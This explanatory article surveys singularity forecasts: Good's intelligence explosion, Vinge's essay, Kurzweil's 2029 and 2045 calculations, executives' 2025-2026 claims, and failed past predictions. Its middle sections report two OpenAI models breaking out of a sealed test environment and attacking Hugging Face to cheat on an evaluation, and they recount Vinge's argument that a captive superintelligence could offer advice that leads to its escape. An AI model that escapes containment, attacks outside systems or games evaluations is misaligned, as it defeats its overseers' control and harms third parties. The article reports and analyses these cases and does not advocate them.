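# Technological singularity forecasts: the predicted dates, and the claims about AI control, energy, immortality and faster-than-light travel

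## What does the popular singularity story claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period when technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or direct. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations stop working. Scientists and science fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Since 2025, the heads of several large AI companies have said publicly that the singularity is close or has already begun.

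In the popular singularity story, researchers build an AI as intelligent as a person within years or a few decades. That AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and progress keeps accelerating. The machines escape human control or take control themselves. They then solve problems that people have been unable to solve, supplying almost unlimited energy, ending ageing, and finding a way to travel faster than light.

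Each step is a separate claim. A person can expect human-level AI soon and still doubt that it will improve itself at a runaway pace. Machines could become far more capable than people while people kept the power to switch them off. No amount of intelligence will produce a faster-than-light ship if the laws of physics forbid one. The whole story is also less probable than any of its parts. If each of the six claims (a date for human-level AI, runaway progress, AI control, energy, ageing, faster-than-light travel) were 80% likely given the ones before it, all six together would be about 26% likely.

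Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and a looser one makes the forecast date earlier. In *Making AI Inevitable*, for example, Fisher and Severini (2025) require only that an AGI match or surpass people "across a range of different tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast if it takes months or less.

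### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The fear of machine control is older than the word "singularity" in its present sense. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) recounts that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann had spoken of accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, not progress driven by a superhuman machine.

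In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) argued that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one with a baby's would cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good expected science to then develop explosively, with major medical advances every month and the elimination of disease leading to overpopulation. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but probably didn't. The volume's editor added a note that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a long time even with a very good AI.

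Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its best-known passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

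The first half of Good's argument is hard to fault. A machine that is better than people at everything intellectual is also better at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion doesn't follow from this alone, because each round of improvement could be smaller than the last. If the first redesign improves the machine by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. Good's definition can't settle whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next, which is an empirical question.

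Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its name. He first put it into print in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, writing that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Vinge (1993) set out the argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. Because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

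Vinge based his claim about the speed of what follows on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals, and each generation could create the next in less time. He thought that nobody could stop this by agreement, because every advance in automation brings such military and commercial advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first.

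Vinge also rejected Good's hope that the machine would be docile. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. This argument shows that confinement is risky if the captive wants to get out, which Vinge assumed, and if the captors act on what it tells them.

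Vinge was less certain about the singularity than his reputation suggests. He wrote that it might never come if single neurons compute much more than most researchers believed, because the computers of 1992 might then fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate increasingly complex design work. He also listed routes to superhuman intelligence that don't require independent AI, including networks of people and computers, direct links between brains and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind.

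The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version centres on people merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045, using a calculation that the next section examines. As Fisher and Severini summarise his reasoning, any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but a new one takes over as the old one flattens, so the series as a whole keeps accelerating. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He extends it back to the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence has spread from Earth and reorganised the matter of the universe for computation.

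### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for at least three different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, separated them and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The first is Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change. Its core observation is that advances in technology speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.

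Yudkowsky named the second the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes, and credited it to Vinge. On this view, minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that future, because a person would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, just as they would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

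The third is Good's intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which smarter minds make still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces superintelligence before reaching a physical limit.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's hardware trend to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human minds will not change it. An intelligence explosion would break the trend, and an event horizon would make the forecast pointless. The popular story combines these conflicting claims. It takes a date from smooth curves, predicts an explosion that would bend those curves, and then describes in some detail a world that supposedly nobody can foresee.

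The strong form of the event horizon is probably the weakest of these claims. A poor chess player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win. A post in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* makes a similar point about animals, which understand very little of human life but predict enough of human behaviour to survive alongside people. People might likewise foresee some simple features of a world run by minds far beyond their own, such as the physical limits those minds would face.

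### Four kinds of growth

Speakers on this subject use the word "exponential" more than any other, and they often use it for growth that isn't exponential. All four quantities in the table below start at 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 a year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential: doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Hyperbolic: 5 ÷ (5 − year) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |
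| S-shaped: levels off at 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 9.6 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. An exponentially growing quantity becomes enormous but is finite on every date. From any point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the future steep, so no year on it is special. A forecaster who wants a date has to add a threshold from somewhere else, such as the computing power of a human brain.

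Hyperbolic growth is the kind that produces a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which the quantity becomes infinite. Its percentage rate rises as the quantity rises. In the table, the yearly increase goes from 25% to 33%, then to 50% and 100%. The first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Vinge's argument implies this pattern, in which each generation of machines arrives sooner than the last, although he called it "an exponential runaway". No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must stop being accurate before its final date. Hyperbolic growth can also look unremarkable until late. In the table, the hyperbolic quantity only catches up with the linear one in year 4.

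S-shaped growth starts fast and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the table, it is ahead of the exponential for the first two years. Someone with only the early figures cannot reliably tell these curves apart, and much of the dispute over the singularity stems from that difficulty.

### Whose story is it?

None of the three founding authors told the whole popular story. Good expected the end of disease, and wanted a single machine "under the control of the United Nations". Vinge thought human extinction was possible. In his best case, people would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe allowed, but he doubted that immortality would suit a human mind, because one that stayed at the same capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. Cheap energy and faster-than-light travel play no part in his 1993 essay. Kurzweil expects people to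 merge with AI, which is different from being ruled by it, and he treats expansion faster than light as a conjecture.

The promise of general abundance comes more from the people who now build AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a Stanford audience in June 2026 that his pitch to investors in 2010 was to first solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that both intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that people could then in theory have anything else, given good governance. He did not forecast an AI takeover, but he said the industry still had to solve the problem of making AI systems act on what people really want.

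The loss of control in the middle of the story also fits badly with the cure for ageing at its end, because machines that had escaped human control would cure ageing for people only if they had some reason to. Good saw this difficulty and addressed it with his proviso that the machine be docile. Speakers who include both outcomes usually present them as alternatives. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that self-improving AI could greatly speed up research in biology and other fields and that humanity might lose control of it, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. He thought a good outcome was possible, but likely only if the whole industry left its default path.

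### "We are now in the singularity"

Altman's essay of June 2025 began by stating that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. The change he described was mild. AI was helping researchers to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In time, robots would build more robots, and data centres would help to build more data centres. People would get used to each wonder in turn, and progress would follow "one smooth curve". In Yudkowsky's terms, this is accelerating change, although Altman calls it an event horizon. Altman even gave dates for developments past the horizon, with AI systems producing novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

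Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, went further in January 2026, when he said in a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse reported that he expected extraordinary abundance to follow, and that he compared the singularity to an event horizon because it is a point of no return. Vinge had instead chosen the black hole as a metaphor because nobody can see into it.

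Hassabis was more cautious, saying at Google's developer conference in May 2026 that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and admitted that he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists prepare. So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which AI coding tools make human engineers more productive.

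In July 2026, Altman dropped his earlier qualifications and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days before, two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put the claim to industry analyst Brian Jackson, who was not persuaded. Jackson said the models had crossed a boundary, but they were pursuing a task people had set, they had no goals or means of support of their own, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

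The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised the more basic objection that, as far as he knew, none of these speakers had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and argued that none had been met. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, it has not arrived, because people can still switch the machines off. If it means abundance, that has not arrived either, and some employers who had cut staff in favour of AI were hiring again. Kurzweil's merger through brain implants may be decades or centuries away. As for Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus counted at most two of ten expert-level feats that AI could then perform. That count predates the autumn's AI proofs in mathematics and would need revising, but his complaint about definitions does not depend on it. Marcus thought "foothills" was the safer word.

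Some critics judge these claims against a definition of the singularity. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, take from Vinge the requirements that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence and that it improve itself. They argue that a language model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so the models that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. This is true of those models but does not address Good's loop, in which a machine designs its successor and need not alter itself. Their stronger objection to Altman's claim is that people still start and direct every round of improvement. A later section examines how much of that work AI has taken over.

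Such statements became more common in the autumn. The payments company Stripe had already told investors that the singularity began on 1 January 2026, though it conceded that this was "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" (TechSpot, 2026). In October, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity's early stages were under way. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) gives his reason, which was that AI was starting to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own. On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though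 most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026).

Musk judged AI by its mathematics, while LeCun judged it by its performance in driving and robotics. Superintelligence usually means outperforming humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and one proof, however great, is evidence about only one of them. On Hassabis's reading, by contrast, the claim that we are living in the singularity is nearly true by definition, so it predicts very little.

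### Is it a religion?

Critics have long compared the singularity with religious prophecy. In both stories, a transforming event is near, a higher intelligence arrives, people escape death, and believers ascend to the heavens. The science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at a conference on the singularity in 2008, calls the movement a cult. He writes in *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025) that its members are too smart to worship God, so they worship technology, which they hope will let them live for ever. He draws on *More Everything Forever*, in which the astrophysicist Adam Becker treats superintelligence, immortality and space colonisation as parts of one creed, and examines whether each is feasible or desirable and what the creed's wealthy backers want from it.

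Kurzweil's own language invites comparison with religion. He has called the singularity humanity's "destiny" and has described the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. He answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

A forecast of long life or catastrophe can be true even if it echoes older religious hopes and fears, though, and people can hold a true belief because it comforts them. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about readers who dismissed the singularity as "geek religion" without having encountered any of the three theses. The resemblance is still a good reason to check the evidence more carefully, because people tend to be lenient with arguments for what they badly want to be true.

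The comparison does count against arguments that treat the outcome as fixed in advance. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who hold that the transformation is inevitable, such as Kurzweil, from those who think it only likely. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the second group because he made the forecast depend on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Bostrom thought that both conditions probably hold but that neither is guaranteed. Horgan's better objections are also factual. He told the 2008 audience that science had made little or no progress against cancer and schizophrenia and could not explain how brains produce minds, so growth in computing power did not prove that every other field was advancing.

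## How did Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by extending a curve for the price of computing to the year when the computing power produced worldwide would be a billion times that of all human brains. His 2029 date is a looser judgement about when the hardware and software for human-level AI will both be ready. Both dates depend on his claim that computing improves exponentially and will keep doing so after any particular kind of computer reaches its limits.

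### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers lead to faster improvement. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further.

His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought at each date. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth forms a straight line, and found that his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

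Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of that chart. The earlier part covers electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Kurzweil counted four times when a new technology replaced one whose progress was slowing. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to come next.

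*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, contains a small mathematical model of the process. The model assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which makes the growth exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, producing "double exponential" growth.

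Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to get a date from his double exponential curve, because the curve becomes extremely steep but stays finite on every date. He also considered hyperbolic growth, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, but rejected it because matter and energy seem to be finite. In the book's *Epilogue* he repeated that his Singularity involves vast but finite quantities.

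### The calculation for 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from Kurzweil's 2005 book. The version below adds the brain estimate from his 2001 essay.

1. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and each connection performs about 200 calculations a second. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which Kurzweil later rounded to 10¹⁶, or ten million billion.
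2. Ten billion brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations a second. Kurzweil treated this total as fixed.
3. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and would spend $1 trillion a year by 2030.
4. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations a second. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers will match all human brains.
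5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. Each year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil thought the fourth step was too small a change to count as the Singularity, but the fifth was large enough. Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *A singularity q + a* that the intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

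The arithmetic can be simplified. Because yearly spending is a billion times $1,000, the billionfold threshold falls in the year when a single $1,000 computer matches the whole human race. Kurzweil's appendix has a formula for this, fitted to the twentieth-century data, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

By the formula in Kurzweil's appendix, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049, four years after his more famous date of 2045.

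### The judgement behind 2029

Kurzweil first published the 2029 date in 1999, as the year by which a computer would pass the Turing test. To pass, a machine must exchange text messages with judges who are also messaging a person, and the judges must be unable to tell which is which. In 2005 he gave separate reasons for expecting the necessary hardware and software by 2029, but the date does not come from an equation.

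He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2010, and the same computing power to cost $1,000 by 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, and researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and he allowed a few more years to turn them into working AI, which took him to the end of the 2020s.

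Kurzweil has not always predicted the same achievement for 2029. In 2017 he still predicted that an AI would pass "a valid Turing test", according to *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017). Elsewhere he has said that an AI will be able to do everything any human can by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). That is a much harder standard, since a machine could hold a convincing conversation and still be unable to repair a boiler.

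### How much do the dates move when the inputs change?

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. He also estimated that a simulation capturing the important details of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹ calculations a second. The table applies his formula to three estimates of that capacity, with yearly spending held at $1 trillion.

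| Calculations per second in one brain | $1,000 matches one brain | Yearly output is a billion times all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2013 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2049 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2031 | 2055 |

If the brain were a thousand times more powerful than Kurzweil assumed, the second date would be only about six years later. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and by the 2040s the formula has computing power doubling in well under a year. Every error in the inputs has a similarly reduced effect on the date, which is why Kurzweil could be relaxed about them.

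This robustness depends entirely on fast doubling. If computing power doubled every two years, the same error would move the date by twenty years. The date also depends on the threshold chosen, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and spending is the same, yearly output matches all human brains in 2026, exceeds them a thousandfold in 2034 and a millionfold in 2042, and reaches a trillion times their capacity in 2055.

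AI Impacts made this objection in 2015. A billionfold excess might be a sensible upper limit, a point by which something dramatic should surely have happened, but Kurzweil did not explain why the events of the mid-2040s would transform society when those of the early 2030s would not. The factor of a billion also treats computing power as if it were intelligence. By that measure, a thousand people are a thousand times as intelligent as one person, which is doubtful.

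Researchers don't even agree on what to count. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures how fast a system can pass information between its parts, since moving data can limit a computer more than calculating does. It estimates the brain's performance at 18 trillion to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS), within a factor of ten of the supercomputers of the time. Renting equivalent hardware would then have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

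### Has computing kept to the curve?

In his sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." The growth in computing power is extraordinary, but it doesn't imply that the Singularity is on schedule.

In 2005 Kurzweil said that computing power per dollar was doubling about every year, and his formula implies a gain of roughly 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The actual gain was 11,200-fold, about a twentieth of that. Under his formula, computing would have reached that level in 2019. The actual gain means a doubling every 16 months, the figure he now uses. The book also gives a 2.8 billion-fold gain between 1969 and 2016, which means a doubling every 18 months.

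The more serious problem is that growth in computing has largely stopped accelerating. In 2001, Kurzweil stressed that his points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. He describes the equivalent chart in the 2024 book, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as "a roughly straight line". A straight line on such a chart means ordinary exponential growth, and the gap between that and accelerating growth becomes very large over two decades. If $1,000 had bought one brain's worth of computing in 2023, as the formula predicted, and that amount then doubled every 16 months, $1,000 would buy the capacity of all human brains in about 2067.

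Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a hundredth of his 2005 figure, which moves the calculated date from 2067 to about 2058. To bring it back to 2045, the world would need to spend about a thousand times more on computing, or a quadrillion dollars a year, several times the size of the world economy. Lowering the threshold from a billion to a million would have the same effect. Kurzweil used to say a billionfold, but he now writes that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new one describes the enlargement of human minds rather than a year's output of computers. He has kept the 2045 date even though the doubling time, the brain estimate and the threshold have all changed.

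Kurzweil's data track the best machine available at each date and stop in 2023, so they cannot show whether progress has been faster or slower since then. They do support the claim that computing has become cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate for more than eighty years, through several changes of technology. This is a weaker claim than the one he made in 2005.

It is harder to judge whether a new computing technology will arrive in time. In a 2005 review, the economist John Quiggin called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's whole argument. He reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he thought it still applied. Kurzweil has always answered that Moore's law describes only the fifth technology in the series, but the sixth has not arrived on his schedule. The chips that train today's AI are still silicon integrated circuits, and much of their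 advantage comes from designs that do many simple calculations at once. The four earlier transitions are decent evidence that engineers look hard for a replacement when a valuable technology stalls, but they don't guarantee that one exists.

### Does the choice of milestones create the acceleration?

Kurzweil presents computing as one case of a pattern that runs through all of history, in which the gaps between milestones shrink steadily towards the present. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early tools such as the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the World Wide Web spread in less than ten years.

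A historian could produce the same pattern just by remembering recent events in more detail. Suppose someone picks milestones 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the time of writing. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before, so the milestones seem to converge on the present. A historian who did the same in 1800 would have found them converging on 1800. Adding more milestones doesn't solve the problem, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as one.

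Critics see a similar bias in the technologies he plots. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accuses him of cherry-picking and ignoring many technologies that haven't followed the law. One of his charts in 2005 showed the clock speed of microprocessors, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly at about that time, after reaching several billion cycles a second, and Kurzweil still gives that figure in 2024.

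The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects to Kurzweil's use of an exponential curve, arguing that nothing in nature follows one for ever and that an S-shaped curve models real growth better. Kurzweil often speaks of a "knee" where the exponential turns sharply upwards, and he now places it in the early 2020s. However, the position of the knee on an exponential curve depends on the scale of the chart. Modis calculates that if the curve is S-shaped, a quantity at the apparent knee can grow only about another hundredfold.

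These criticisms weaken the 2045 forecast less than they may seem to, because the calculation uses the price of computing, not the historical milestones. They do weaken the idea of a universal law, which is Kurzweil's main reason for confidence that something new will always keep the trend going.

### Does computing power bring intelligence?

In 2001, Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He later said in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* that computers would be powerful enough to simulate a brain by 2020, before scientists fully understood how the brain works. His argument depended on scientists reaching that understanding within a few years.

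Many critics thought the software would not be ready when the hardware was. The neuroscientist David Linden said that Kurzweil had confused collecting biological data with understanding it. Data might grow exponentially while understanding grew only linearly, as had happened in genetics after DNA sequencing became cheap. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil had argued that software would develop quickly but had not measured its progress in years, so he had not shown that it would be ready in time.

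Kurzweil has so far been mostly right about what AI would achieve but mostly wrong about how, as his critics argued. The AI systems that now write software and prove theorems are large neural networks, webs of simple units whose connections a computer adjusts during training until the network gives good answers. These networks only loosely resemble a brain and did not come from detailed models of brain regions.

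In the 2024 book, Kurzweil uses the history of neural networks to support his emphasis on hardware. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built a one-layer network that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought that more layers would solve the problem. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks like his could not perform certain simple tasks, and most of the funding disappeared. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having tested his idea. Networks with many layers did work in the 2010s, once the computing power and training data they needed became affordable.

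This is good evidence that scale matters, and far better than anything Kurzweil had in 2005. Many researchers had expected human-like abilities to require a deep theory of the mind, but a fairly general learning method got much further than they expected once it had enough computing power and data. The main qualification, which Kurzweil's account also contains, is that extra computing power helps only when somebody has a method that can use it. For decades, other researchers wrote AI programs as lists of explicit rules, and each new rule could clash with those already there. A set of 10 rules has 1,023 possible combinations that might go wrong, and a set of 100 has more than a thousand billion billion billion. Faster computers could not make that approach work, and a price curve cannot be used to predict when people will find a method that benefits from them.

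The success of neural networks makes 2029 look much more reasonable than it did in 2005, even though Kurzweil's reasoning was partly wrong. It lends less support to 2045, which depends on decades of further growth and an arbitrary threshold.

Kurzweil has not moved either date. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he said that 2029 was "now starting to look like a conservative view". *Kurzweil: "Deaths from ageing will disappear after 2032"* (Cha, 2026) reported that he told a San Francisco conference in April 2026 that AGI would arrive by 2029 at the latest. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) quoted his answer on whether people should merge with AI. He said that people had already put language and purpose into machines, and that this was "a way of us expanding who we are". If using such a machine counts as merging with it, the merger has already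 begun and needs no brain implants, which makes it harder to say what would fulfil the 2045 forecast.

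## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Forecasters have been predicting dates for a singularity, or for the arrival of human-level AI, for more than a century, and nearly all the dates that have passed were too early. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the most precise of these forecasts in *Doomsday* (1960), where they calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

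In most species, they argued, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might become better at keeping itself fed and alive, and grow faster still. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the size of the population. They fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest from the time of Christ and the latest from 1958:

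N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The population doubles each time half of the remaining years pass, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. At 2026.87, in mid-November 2026, the formula divides by zero.

The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his co-authors also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have dated doomsday using the formula and the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne could have dated it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimated dates would have kept converging for as long as the old pattern lasted, so their convergence made the date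 look trustworthy but could not show that the pattern was about to end.

The formula appeared accurate for decades. Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, the world's population was still above the formula's prediction. But the formula required the growth rate to reach 3% a year by 1994, and the actual rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and was falling. For 2020 the formula gives 27 billion people, when there were fewer than 8 billion. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion.

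The forecast failed because people began to have fewer children than they could feed. Von Foerster was right to expect that technology would keep up with a growing population, but he assumed that people would keep having larger families as living conditions improved. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reported that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. This is about the size of the cut that the 1960 paper called for. The paper suggested heavy taxes on families with more than two children, but most countries reached lower birth rates without them. People could not have reproduced fast enough to follow the formula anyway, since by 2025 it required the population to double in less than a year.

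Von Foerster almost certainly did not believe in the exact date, which would have been his 115th birthday. MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article against critics without admitting to a joke, and never wrote about human population again. His serious point was that such growth has to stop somehow, and that people should choose how.

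The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). The demographer Dalkhat Ediev says the model fits the data from 1600 to about 1950 extraordinarily well (Tiroler Tageszeitung, *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*). The economist Javier Birchenall says the mistake was treating a passing pattern as a timeless law. Anyone who dates an event by extending a curve runs the same risk, including those who now apply hyperbolic growth to AI software. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a purely mathematical study.

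In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal production to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount. Coal production soon stopped doubling at the rate he had assumed, and his deadline has now passed.

### Simon, Good, Vinge, Moravec and Musk

Two prominent forecasts from 1965 were wrong by decades. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could do very little of it in 1985, and in 2026 they still cannot do much of the physical work. Also in 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that engineers would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. His earlier guess had been 1978.

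Vinge's forecast is harder to score because he made it in two forms. In 1993 he allowed thirty years, which ran out in 2023, and he missed that date on any ordinary reading. His wider window, from 2005 to 2030, is still open.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec made separate forecasts for hardware and behaviour. He estimated the brain's power at ten trillion calculations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. He was too cautious about both: Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of that power for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 had it too. Moravec also thought that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038. That forecast is still open, but the cheap hardware arrived more than ten years early without making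 such robots common.

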